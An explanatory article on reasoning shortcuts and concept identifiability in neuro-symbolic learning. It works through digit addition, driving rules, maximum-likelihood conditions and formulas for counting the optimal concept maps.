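# Identifiability of concepts in neuro-symbolic learning: when rules and labels determine the intended concept map

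## Learning concepts from labels and rules

Neuro-symbolic learning is a branch of machine learning that combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. The neural network turns raw input, like a photograph, into symbols, such as a digit, a colour, or the presence of a pedestrian. The rules, which people write in advance, turn these symbols into a decision. This combination is attractive for uses such as driving or medical diagnosis because the rules keep the decision within known constraints, and a person can read the symbols to see how the decision was made.

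That last benefit holds only if the symbols mean what their names suggest. Annotating every symbol in every image is expensive, so developers usually train the network only on inputs paired with final decisions. Several readings of the symbols may fit such data equally well. Research on the identifiability of concepts studies when the intended reading is the only one that fits.

### A network that learns digits from sums

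*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for systems of this kind and a task that much later work reuses. The system receives two images of handwritten digits, say a 3 and a 5. A neural network outputs a digit for each image, and a rule adds the two digits to give 8. The training data contain the two images and their sum, with no label for either digit.

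A system of this kind is called a neuro-symbolic predictor. Its symbols are the *concepts*, which in digit addition are the left digit and the right digit. A *concept vector*, such as (3, 5), assigns a value to every concept, and digit addition has 100 possible concept vectors. The *concept extractor* is the neural network that maps an input to concepts or, more often, to a probability distribution over them. The *knowledge base* K is the fixed set of logical rules that determine which labels go with which concepts. In digit addition, the only rule is that the label equals the sum of the two digits. K defines a function from concept vectors to labels, called the *inference layer* β, so β(3, 5) = 8.

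The *support*, or coverage, of a training set is the set of true concept vectors that occur in it. A set with every pair of digits has full support. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, also trained on a version with only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight of even digits and eight of odd digits.

In DeepProbLog the probability of a label is the total probability of all concept vectors that lead to it:

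p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c with β(c) = y.

Suppose that, partway through training, the extractor gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and gives the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 0. Two concept vectors add up to 8. The pair (3, 5) has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the pair (8, 0) has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the label 8 has probability 0.74, which training tries to increase. Putting all the probability on either pair would raise it to 1. Only other training examples can rule out the (8, 0) solution, because reading a 3 as an 8 will give wrong sums elsewhere.

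Learning digits from sums works well with plenty of varied pairs. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), the journal version of the work, compares the system with an ordinary network that classifies pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy was 97.2% and the ordinary network's was 93.5%. With 300 pairs, the accuracies were 67.2% and 23.6%. Reusing the digit network to add two-digit numbers works only if it recognizes the digits correctly. Without further training, it reached 93.4% on that task, close to the 95.2% of a system trained on two-digit numbers.

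DeepProbLog belongs to one of three main families of method.

- **Probabilistic logic** works with the probability that the concepts agree with the rules: DeepProbLog uses it to predict the label, while the Semantic Loss of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turns its negative logarithm into a training penalty.
- **Fuzzy logic** replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that gradient-based training can pass through the rules, as Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, do.
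- **Abductive learning**, which *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) introduced, works backwards from the label: the rules propose concept values consistent with it, and the network trains on those proposals.

The three families behave differently while the extractor spreads probability over several concept vectors. Once it assigns all probability to one vector, each family gives the label that K prescribes for that vector, so a wrong concept vector with the right label can satisfy all three. In abductive learning, several proposals may agree with a label although only one is correct, and a wrong choice becomes training data, so later rounds can reinforce it (*Curriculum Abductive Learning*, 2025).

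### The pedestrian and the red light

A car must decide from a dashcam image whether to stop or go. The only rule in its knowledge base is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light and go otherwise. The training labels are the correct actions. The table shows how three extractors handle each of the four possible scenes.

| True scene | Intended concepts | Names swapped | "Red light" for either | Correct label |
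|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither | go |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | both | both | red light | stop |

All three extractors lead to the correct action in every scene. The rule joins its two conditions with "or", so either one is enough, and the label is the same whichever one the extractor reports. Confusing the two conditions therefore doesn't affect the actions of a car that only ever drives under this rule.

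Faulty extractors cause problems when their concepts are used outside the original task. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ambulance that reuses the same extractor under a new rule, which allows it to pass a red light in an emergency. When there is a pedestrian and no red light, either faulty extractor reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. Explanations are also wrong, since the car stops for a pedestrian but records a red light as the reason. Formal verification is affected too, because a proof that the car "always stops when there is a pedestrian" applies only to whatever the extractor labels as a pedestrian.

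A *reasoning shortcut* is, informally, a way of getting the labels right while following the rules but using wrong concepts. Label accuracy cannot reveal one, because the faulty extractor and the intended one produce the same labels. Testing on held-out images does not help if they come from the same kinds of scene under the same rule. More data does not necessarily help either. In this example, the four rows of the table cover every possible scene, and the faulty extractors label every one correctly. The labels contain no errors and the rule is correct, so cleaning the data or checking the rule would not expose the fault. Detecting it requires comparing the extracted concepts with the true ones, or using them in a task where the difference affects the result.

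Real systems show the same gap. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, models trained on the 16 pairs of even or odd digits got almost every sum right but almost every digit wrong. Their label F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, were 99.3 with the Semantic Loss and 98.1 with Logic Tensor Networks. Their concept F1 scores were 0.2 and 0.3.

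The same team ran DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. With action labels alone, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. When the team added concept labels, the action score fell to 68.2 and the concept score rose to 60.5. This evidence is less clear-cut than the digit result because the model fit the actions imperfectly, some concept annotations are poor, and the concept score stayed well short of perfect even with direct supervision. Still, the network could represent better concepts than the ones it learned from actions, and learning them did not improve its action score.

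### Identifiability, and what it has to do with training

The intended concepts are *identifiable* when every model that fits the training labels as well as possible has those concepts. If a model with other concepts fits just as well, the intended concepts are not identifiable, and better optimisation will not reliably select them. Identifiability does not depend on whether a particular training run reaches the best possible fit.

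Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* when a DeepProbLog model reaches maximum likelihood, meaning that it gives the training labels the highest probability it can. This happens exactly when, for every training example, all the concept vectors to which the model gives any probability agree with the label under the rules. The true concepts satisfy this condition, but other concepts may satisfy it too.

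SATNet is a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples, and its inventors reported that it could solve Sudoku puzzles from images of the digits. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023, work dating from 2020) found that the original code leaked the digit labels into training. Without the leak, accuracy fell to 0% because the network never learned to tell the digits apart. This was a plain training failure, visible in the accuracy, and better training fixed it. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) reached full accuracy without leaked labels by first pre-training the system on the images alone. A reasoning shortcut, by contrast, already fits perfectly, so training has no error left to correct.

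An experiment in the 2019 DeepProbLog article shows failures of both optimisation and identifiability. Each image showed two coins, and the label recorded only whether they showed the same face. Two networks each had to pick out one coin and classify it as heads or tails. Four solutions fit the labels, because the networks can swap heads with tails, swap coins, or do both without changing the predicted label. Over 100 runs, 56 found no solution, which is an optimisation failure. Another 11 found the intended solution, and 33 found one of the other three, which is an identifiability failure. The intended solution therefore made up a quarter of the solutions found, as expected if the labels did not favour any of the four. With ten additional examples that also gave the face of one coin, 92 of 100 runs reached the intended solution.

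Marconato and colleagues showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that whether the intended concepts are identifiable depends on the prior knowledge, the coverage of the data, the training objective and the architecture of the concept extractor.

The knowledge matters because two concepts may play the same role in it, as they do in the stopping rule. If the labels also recorded whether the car must wait for the signal to change, which depends only on red lights, swapping the two concepts' names would produce wrong labels.

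Coverage matters because each example constrains what the network can output. Suppose a single network reads each image separately and learns digit addition from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could output 3 for a 4, 6 for a 5, 1 for a 3 and 4 for a 2, and both sums would still be correct. Adding the example 4 + 4 = 8 forces it to output 4 for a 4, and therefore 5 for a 5, but its outputs for 2 and 3 could still be wrong.

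Besides training for correct labels, developers can add a penalty when a second network cannot rebuild the input from the concepts and a record of the input's style, such as handwriting. This penalizes the extractor in the table that outputs "red light" for everything, because its output does not distinguish a pedestrian from a red light. The penalty does not help against the swap, because the swap loses no information.

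The architecture limits which mistakes are possible. If the part of the network that detects red lights receives only the image patch around the traffic signal, it cannot respond to a pedestrian on the road.

### From early sightings to a theory

Researchers ran into this problem before it had a name. In another experiment from *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, the input was three digit images, and the only supervision was the rule that the third digit is the sum of the first two. The network soon output 0 for every image, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. The paper describes this as a pitfall of supervising only at the level of logic, and counters it by adding a term to the objective that penalises too little variety in the outputs. With a weight of 2 on that term the network still collapsed, with 4 it sometimes recovered, and with 8 it learned the right digits every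 time. In a simplified poker game, 4 of 10 runs went wrong because the network swapped queens and aces or merged two ranks into one, even though some of the examples carried extra labels.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) counted how many different assignments of concepts fit the labels of a task perfectly. They rejected what they described as the consensus at the time, that knowledge ensures good concepts and any exceptions are artefacts of learning.

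That short paper, from March 2023, was one of three that year that formalized the subject. The slightly earlier *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* studied models that learn a series of tasks, where wrong concepts from one task harm learning in the next. It gave a first definition of reasoning shortcuts, along with the theorem on maximum likelihood. Later that year, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* extended the analysis from DeepProbLog to the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, and traced shortcuts to the four factors.

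Marconato and colleagues suggest in their 2026 overview that people expect the symbols a neural network learns to have their intended meanings because symbols in ordinary logic programming mean what the programmer says they mean. In their example, a digit-addition system with separate symbols for the left and right digits may use the left digit's symbols for the right one. Since 2023, researchers have also checked individual tasks for shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, which a solver can work through exhaustively before anyone trains a network.

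## Writing the task down as a mathematical question

Checking a task for reasoning shortcuts before training requires specifying exactly how the data are generated and what it means for a model to fit them. Most theoretical work on these shortcuts uses the same specification, with small variations.

### How the data arise

In the 2023 analysis of reasoning shortcuts by Marconato and colleagues, every training example starts from a vector of true concepts g, such as the digit pair (3, 5) in digit addition. A style s covers everything else that affects the input, such as handwriting. Style is independent of the concepts, so a 3 is no more likely than a 5 to be slanted. The concepts and style produce the input x, which in digit addition is a pair of images. The knowledge base K produces the label y from g alone. The training set contains only x and y.

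In the formulas, f(x) is the extractor's probability distribution over concept vectors for the input x, and c is a learned concept vector. Learned and true vectors come from the same finite set because the analysis assumes that developers have listed the right concepts with the right possible values.

We can imagine a true extractor f₀ that gives the actual probability of each concept vector for every input. For a clearly written 3 and 5, f₀ puts all probability on (3, 5). The aim of training is to find an f that equals f₀.

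### Three assumptions about the data

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues names three assumptions about this process.

*Completeness* means that the image adds no information about the label once the true concepts g are known, and that every label obeys K. According to the overview, all theoretical work on reasoning shortcuts relies on this assumption, and it holds in every task of rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for studying them. It fails when the list of concepts is too short. Two digits cannot add up to 20, so no concept vector explains a pair of images with the label 20. Or suppose that drivers in the training data also stop for roadworks, but the only concepts are pedestrians and red lights. The label for an empty street with roadworks is "stop", so the best-fitting extractor has to report a pedestrian or a red light that is not there.

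*Extrapolability* means that each input has exactly one true concept vector, so f₀ puts all its probability on a single vector. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this invertibility in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. The property fails for a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Suppose people who write this shape mean a 4 in 60% of cases and a 9 in 40%. Next to a clear 1, the label is 5 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, and a perfect extractor must reproduce the 60/40 split. In their paper on continual learning, Marconato and colleagues propose a weaker standard, under which an extractor is good enough if its most probable concept vector matches that of f₀ on every input in the data.

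*Determinism* means that K gives each concept vector exactly one label. Addition is deterministic. The driving rule is too, but only because it covers "go" as well as "stop". The 2023 paper illustrates its driving example with a one-way rule, in which a pedestrian or a red light implies "stop". When neither is present, this rule permits both actions, and the standard formulation of DeepProbLog splits the probability evenly between them.

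Splitting the probability evenly between the labels that the rules allow can force the learned concepts to be wrong. Suppose that drivers in the data stop on 75% of empty roads. The true concept vector, "neither", predicts "stop" with probability 0.5, and any vector with a hazard predicts it with probability 1. Matching the 75% rate requires putting half the probability on "neither" and half on vectors with a hazard, so every best-fitting extractor gives an empty road only a 50% probability of being empty. Marconato and colleagues proved that, when the concepts do not determine the label, a task can have uncertain optima that are not mixtures of definite ones, and that these may be the only optima.

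Digit addition meets all three assumptions. According to the overview, the driving benchmark BDD-OIA also meets extrapolability and determinism, although darkness or a parked van could make it unclear from a dashcam image whether a pedestrian is present.

The theory also assumes that the extractor can be any function from inputs to distributions over concept vectors and that training data is unlimited. A shortcut that remains under these assumptions is not caused by too few examples or too small a network.

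### The best possible fit

Training maximises the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct label. Let p₀(y | x) be the true distribution of labels for an input x, and p(y | x) the model's. For any one input, the expected log-probability splits into two parts:

Σ p₀(y | x) log p(y | x) = − H(p₀) − KL(p₀ ‖ p), summed over all labels y.

H is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how unpredictable the label is given x and does not depend on the model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The best training can do is therefore to bring the divergence to zero on every input. So, as stated in the overview, **a predictor attains maximum likelihood exactly when its label distribution equals the true one** on all inputs that occur in the data, except possibly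 a set with total probability zero.

For a clear 3 and 5, the true distribution gives the label 8 probability 1, so its entropy is zero and the best possible score is log 1 = 0. The half-trained extractor that gave the label 8 a probability of 0.74 scores about −0.30 with natural logarithms. For the scrawled 4 or 9 next to a 1, the best possible average score is about −0.67, which a model reaches by predicting 5 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4.

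The condition constrains the concepts only through the labels that β derives from them. If each input has a single label and the method uses probabilistic logic, the condition reduces to the continual-learning paper's earlier theorem about which concept vectors can have nonzero probability.

### Why other extractors can fit equally well

Each neuro-symbolic method extends β from single concept vectors to probability distributions over them, as DeepProbLog does with its sum of probabilities.

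Suppose that β sends two different concept distributions, p and p′, to the same label distribution q, and that q is the true label distribution for some positive share of the inputs. Then maximum likelihood does not determine the extractor. The overview calls this result non-identifiability, and one can prove it by building the rival extractors:

1. Take all inputs whose true label distribution is q.
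2. Let the extractor f₁ output p on all of them, and let f₂ output p′ on all of them.
3. On every other input, let both copy f₀, which by completeness leads to the true labels.
4. Both extractors now give every input its true label distribution, so both attain maximum likelihood.
5. They disagree on inputs that occur in the data, so at most one of them equals f₀.

In digit addition, let q assign probability 1 to the sum 8, p to the digit pair (3, 5), and p′ to (8, 0). The extractor f₂ then outputs (8, 0) for every pair of images that adds up to 8, including two 4s, and outputs the correct digits for all other pairs. Of the 19 possible sums, only 0 and 18 come from a single pair of digits, so the same construction works for the other 17.

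The proof depends on the extractor being free to process both images together. A network needs this freedom to behave like f₂, which outputs (8, 0) for two 4s and still reads 4 + 3 correctly. A network that reads each image separately cannot do this, so the proof leaves open whether such a network must learn the right digits. The proof also does not show how many rivals exist or what they look like.

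### From extractors to concept maps

An extractor is a function on images, and there are infinitely many images. To describe what an extractor does to the concepts themselves, the theory averages its output over all inputs with the same true concepts:

α(g) = the average of f(x) over all inputs x whose true concept vector is g.

The function α, the *concept map* of f, takes a true concept vector and returns a distribution over learned ones. Under extrapolability, the true extractor f₀ outputs g on every input whose true concept vector is g, so its concept map is the identity, α(g) = g. Without extrapolability, even the true extractor can have a different map. If 5% of handwritten 4s are scrawls to which f₀ assigns probability 0.6 of being a 4 and 0.4 of being a 9, its map sends the digit 4 to 9 with probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

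Averaging can hide differences between extractors. Suppose half of the scenes with a pedestrian and no red light are daytime scenes. One extractor reports "pedestrian" with certainty by day and "red light" with certainty by night. Another assigns probability one half to each in every scene. The two extractors give different outputs on every image but have the same α.

This cannot happen when α(g) is a single definite concept vector c, because the average probability of c is then 1. No probability exceeds 1, so f must give c a probability of 1 on almost every input with true concepts g, whatever its style. Lemma 1 of the 2023 paper therefore states that deterministic concept maps correspond one-to-one with deterministic extractors that give the same output for all inputs with the same true concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues restate the lemma with an explicit exception for sets of inputs with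 probability zero.

The lemma also transfers the condition for the best fit from inputs to concepts. If the concept map is deterministic, the model's label for an input with true concepts g is β(α(g)). The correct label is β(g). The model therefore attains maximum likelihood exactly when

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support.

A map that satisfies this equation is an *optimal concept map*. The identity always satisfies it. Formally, a *reasoning shortcut* is any other optimal concept map that the extractor can produce.

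Moving from inputs to averages is safe only because of the assumptions that each input has one true concept vector and each concept vector has one label. Suppose an extractor gives the correct label a probability of 1 on half of the images with concepts g and 0.5 on the other half. Its average log-probability is about −0.35, but the logarithm of its average probability, 0.75, is about −0.29, which makes the extractor look better than it is. Under the assumptions, the best score is 0, and both calculations give 0 exactly when the correct label has probability 1 on practically every image.

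### A question about finite functions

The equation β(α(g)) = β(g) contains no images or network weights. The set of concept vectors is finite, so there are finitely many deterministic maps α. With a pedestrian and a red light as the only concepts, there are four concept vectors and 4⁴ = 256 maps. Two of these maps correspond to the faulty extractors in the driving example. Both give the correct label in all four scenes, so they satisfy the equation, and they can be found without training a network.

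Digit addition has 100 concept vectors and therefore 100¹⁰⁰ maps. That is too many to list, but a short argument can settle whether a particular map is optimal. Bortolotti and colleagues use a task in which the label is whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. One map replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 2, so (7, 4) becomes (1, 0), and both pairs have an odd sum. This replacement never changes whether the sum is odd, so the map gives the correct label on all 100 pairs.

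The equation treats all optimal maps alike, but training may favour some over others. Bortolotti and colleagues observed that models trained on the parity task tend to learn maps that collapse many digits into a few, which they interpret as a hint of a bias towards simple functions. Counting the optimal maps shows whether the labels determine the concepts, but it does not predict which map a network will learn when several are optimal.

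*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) starts from the same equation and describes a shortcut as a relabelling of the concepts that leaves the output unchanged. The paper calls the set of concept vectors that such relabellings can reach a *confusion set*. If the extractor can learn any map, the confusion set for the sum 8 consists of the nine pairs from (0, 8) to (8, 0).

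The equation applies only on the support, so it places no constraint on α for digit pairs missing from the training data. If the data contain every pair except (9, 9), a map could be correct on the other 99 pairs and send (9, 9) to (2, 7). The 2026 overview counts this map as a reasoning shortcut, even though its extractor makes no mistakes on the kind of input it was trained on. The overview reserves the term *shortcut predictor* for a model that attains maximum likelihood but has wrong concepts on inputs in the support. With full support, every reasoning shortcut comes from a shortcut predictor.

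### Why all methods share the deterministic shortcuts

The equation for an optimal map uses β only on single, definite concept vectors. Methods that respect K all give the same label there, so a deterministic map that is optimal for one is optimal for the rest. Take images of a 3 and a 5 with the label 8, and an extractor that outputs (8, 0) with certainty:

- In DeepProbLog, the pairs that add up to 8 have a total probability of 1, which is the maximum.
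- The Semantic Loss is the negative logarithm of the same total, so the penalty is 0.
- In Logic Tensor Networks, the statement "8 + 0 = 8" has a degree of truth of 1, so the loss is also 0.
- Abductive learning searches for the concept vector closest to the network's own prediction among those that agree with the label. The prediction (8, 0) already agrees, so it becomes the training target, and the network has nothing to correct.

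Fuzzy methods agree with ordinary logic when every concept is 0 or 1, if their operators come from a *t-norm*, a fuzzy version of "and" that matches the ordinary one on those values. The Semantic Loss does not fit the scheme exactly, because it trains a network to predict the labels directly instead of deriving them from the concepts. Marconato and colleagues nevertheless find that deterministic shortcuts behave essentially the same way in all these models.

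Switching methods therefore cannot remove a deterministic shortcut. It may change which shortcut the network learns, because the methods produce different gradients while the extractor's predictions are still uncertain.

Whether an uncertain extractor is a shortcut, however, can depend on the method, because the methods extend β to distributions in different ways. The 2023 paper gives an example that fits the driving rule. Suppose that an extractor puts half its probability on "pedestrian only" and half on "red light only" whenever there is some hazard. In probabilistic logic, the probability of "stop" is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, a perfect fit, so the extractor is a shortcut. Logic Tensor Networks, with their default operators, compute the truth of "a or b" as a + b − ab, which gives 0.75 here, so the loss is not minimal and the extractor is not a shortcut.

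The difference arises because the fuzzy formula uses only the two separate values of 0.5, which don't show that the extractor always predicts exactly one of the two hazards. Standard versions of DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss also cannot represent this dependence, because they predict each concept independently.

In fuzzy methods, two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can turn into different fuzzy formulas, as Marconato and colleagues note in the overview. Rewriting K can therefore change which uncertain extractors are optimal for such a method. It does not change the deterministic shortcuts, because all versions of the rule agree when every concept is definitely true or false.

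## Counting the concept maps that fit every label

Whether the labels determine the concepts depends on how many concept maps are optimal. For small tasks, a person can count them by hand.

### The counting theorem

Marconato and colleagues proved the counting formula as Theorem 2 of their 2023 paper. It assumes that each input has one true concept vector and that each concept vector has one label. The number of optimal concept maps is then

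Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support}, summed over every α in A.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- β(α(g)) = β(g) is the condition for an optimal map: the learned concept vector must lead to the correct label.
- "For every g in the support" means that one wrong label on one concept vector in the training data disqualifies the map.
- 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, so each map adds one to the sum or nothing.
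- A is the set of deterministic maps that the extractor can produce. If the extractor can learn any function of the whole input, A contains every function from concept vectors to concept vectors. With N concept vectors there are N to the power N such functions.

The formula depends on the knowledge through β, on the data through the support, and on the architecture through A. The training objective determines the condition inside the braces, and an extra training signal, such as labels for some concepts, adds another.

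The sum is never less than 1, because the identity always passes. The number of shortcuts is the sum minus one.

Papers differ on whether the count includes the identity. The 2023 theorem includes it, as does *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024), which introduced rsbench and correctly concludes that a task has shortcuts when the count is above 1. The 2026 overview subtracts the identity but still states that a task admits shortcuts when the result is greater than 1. This should read "greater than 0", as one of the overview's own examples shows. Suppose the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, and a single network reads each bit separately. The only shortcut is the map that flips every bit, so the count without the identity is 1. Under the overview's threshold,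 this task would count as safe, although a model could fit every label while getting every bit wrong.

### A closed form for full coverage

If the training data contain every concept vector and the extractor can learn any map, the sum reduces to a short product. Marconato and colleagues derive this result in an appendix to the 2023 paper. Let n(y) be the number of concept vectors that lead to the label y.

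1. A map is optimal when it sends each concept vector to one with the same label.
2. A vector with label y therefore has n(y) permitted destinations, including itself.
3. The extractor can learn any map, so the choice for one vector does not restrict the choice for another.
4. The n(y) vectors with label y together allow n(y) × n(y) × … × n(y) combinations, with n(y) factors, which is n(y) to the power n(y).
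5. The choices for different labels are also independent, so the numbers for all labels multiply.

The number of optimal maps is therefore

Π n(y)^n(y), multiplied over every label y.

A label that comes from only one concept vector contributes a factor of 1, because any concept map that fits the label must give that vector. A label with two vectors contributes 4, and one with ten vectors contributes 10 billion.

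The product runs over labels, but in the benchmark paper Bortolotti and colleagues write it as a product over concept vectors, which counts each label's factor several times. For the XOR of two bits, their version gives 256, the number of all maps, including those that get labels wrong.

The count depends on both conditions. If a concept vector is missing from the data, a concept map can send it to any value, which raises the count. An extractor that processes each object separately allows fewer maps, which lowers it. Counting shortcuts under arbitrary constraints is #P-complete, according to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, so no efficient general method is known.

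The same reasoning applies when some examples have concept labels. If annotators label all the concepts for v(y) of the vectors that lead to y, the extractor's output on those vectors is fixed, and the factor for y falls to n(y)^(n(y) − v(y)). In digit addition with an unrestricted extractor, the count falls to 1 only if every pair except (0, 0) and (9, 9) has concept labels.

### Five rules worked through

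The table applies the closed form to five rules, with full coverage and an unrestricted extractor.

| Rule | Concept vectors per label | All maps | Optimal maps | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 2 and 2 | 4⁴ = 256 | 2² × 2² = 16 | 15 |
| OR of two bits | 1 and 3 | 4⁴ = 256 | 1¹ × 3³ = 27 | 26 |
| Go or stop, three concepts | 1 and 7 | 8⁸ = 16,777,216 | 1¹ × 7⁷ = 823,543 | 823,542 |
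| Sum of two digits | 1, 2, …, 9, 10, 9, …, 2, 1 | 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ |
| 2C₁ + C₂, two bits | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 4⁴ = 256 | 1 | 0 |

Under XOR, the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the label 0, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the label 1. Each vector can map to itself or to the other vector with the same label, so 16 maps fit every label. One is the intended map and the other 15 are shortcuts. One shortcut flips both bits of every vector. Another sends (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves the other two vectors unchanged, so the first bit is always 0 and the second equals the label.

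Under the **OR** rule, the car stops for a pedestrian or a red light. The scene with neither is the only one with its label, so every optimal map assigns it the correct concepts. Each of the three scenes with a hazard can be mapped to any of the three, which gives 27 maps. One is the intended map, and the other 26 are shortcuts, including the two faulty extractors from the driving example.

**Driving with three concepts.** The 2026 overview adds a green light to the example. Suppose the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, and must stop in the other seven cases. Those seven cases share a label, so a map can send each of them to any of the seven without changing the label, which gives 7⁷ optimal maps.

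This count depends on the exact wording of the rule. Taken literally, the formula in the overview's example permits neither action when the road is clear and no light is showing. The count of 823,543 comes from treating that case as "stop". An earlier example in the overview lets the car go whenever there is no pedestrian or red light. Two concept vectors then lead to "go" and six to "stop", so the count is 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624. This one case changes the count by a factor of more than four, so anyone counting shortcuts should first check that the rules assign a label to every concept vector.

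For addition, one pair of digits gives the sum 0, two pairs give 1, and so on up to ten pairs for 9. The number of pairs then falls back to one for the sum 18. The product is (1¹ × 2² × … × 9⁹)² × 10¹⁰. The part in brackets is about 2.16 × 10³⁴, so the product is about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸.

If C₁ and C₂ are bits, the rule 2C₁ + C₂ gives a different label, from 0 to 3, for each concept vector. The identity is therefore the only optimal map, whatever the extractor. This depends on the range of the concepts. If C₁ and C₂ are digits from 0 to 9, the pairs (0, 2) and (1, 0) both give 2, and the same rule has about 5 × 10⁵⁹ optimal maps. For digits, the rule 10C₁ + C₂ would again make the identity the only optimal map.

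### Published counts for common data sets

In the same appendix, Marconato and colleagues count the optimal maps for the data sets in their experiments. The settings vary, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

| Data set | What the extractor can do | Optimal maps |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of three bits | read all bits together | 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 |
| Digit addition, all pairs | read both digits together | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ |
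| BDD-OIA driving scenes | read the concepts for each group of actions together | about 1.3 × 10⁹⁰³ |
| Even-odd addition, 16 pairs | read each digit separately | 49 as printed, 36 when recalculated |
| Three sums of the digits 0 to 3 | read each digit separately | 2 |
| Three products of the digits 0 to 3 | read each digit separately | 8 as printed, 20 with all ten digits as outputs |

The BDD-OIA count multiplies separate results for moving forward or stopping, turning left, and turning right. For moving forward or stopping, the concepts form 288 permitted combinations, of which 280 lead to "stop", so this label contributes a factor of 280²⁸⁰. The calculation excludes maps that mix concepts from different groups, such as one that uses a left-lane concept to record a pedestrian. Applying the closed form to all 21 concepts at once gives a number with about 6.7 million digits.

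Marconato and colleagues make a small error in their even-odd count. The equations for the even digits are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If the network reads an 8 as t, it must read a 2 as 10 − t, a 4 as 12 − t, a 6 as t − 2 and a 0 as 8 − t to keep the sums correct. These are all digits only if t is from 3 to 8, so there are six solutions. Marconato and colleagues list seven because they exclude t = 3, which works, and include t = 2 and t = 9, which do not. The odd digits also have six solutions, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 maps in total, of which 35 are shortcuts. Their conclusion that the task has shortcuts still holds.

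The last two rows come from a task with only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. When the labels are sums, the network can read the digits correctly or read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. When the labels are products, it must read 0 correctly, can swap 1 and 3, and can read 2 as anything, because 2 appears only with 0. The printed count includes only four readings of 2, but the network has ten possible outputs.

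Requiring both the sum and the product leaves only the correct reading, because the alternative reading that fits the sums turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1. DeepProbLog's training results are consistent with this count. Its concept F1 score was 0.0 with sums alone, 37.6 with products alone, and 99.8 with both.

### What the number means

The count is a property of the task and the set of maps that the extractor can produce. The 2026 overview includes a theorem that if there are no shortcuts, every perfectly fitting model has the intended concepts, provided that the method cannot improve its fit by spreading probability over concept vectors with different labels.

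A positive count is useful for comparing versions of the same task. Suppose the labels for digit addition also included the product of the digits. The sum and product together determine the two digits but not their order. Each of the 45 pairs of different digits then shares its label only with its reversal, so the count falls from about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ to 4⁴⁵, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷.

The count grows quickly with the number of concept vectors, even if each label leaves only a few candidates, so its raw size is a poor way to compare tasks. Dividing the logarithm of the count by the number of concept vectors removes this effect. If all concept vectors are equally common, the result in base 2 is the average number of bits of information about the concepts that the label leaves out. For the XOR of two bits it is log₂ 16 / 4 = 1 bit. For digit addition it is about 2.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among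 six equally likely pairs. The difference is modest, although the raw counts for the two tasks differ by a factor of more than 10⁷⁷.

Ranking tasks by their raw counts can also be wrong once the architecture changes. Addition has far more shortcuts than XOR when the extractor processes both images together, but when the same network processes each image separately, addition has none and XOR still has the map that flips every bit.

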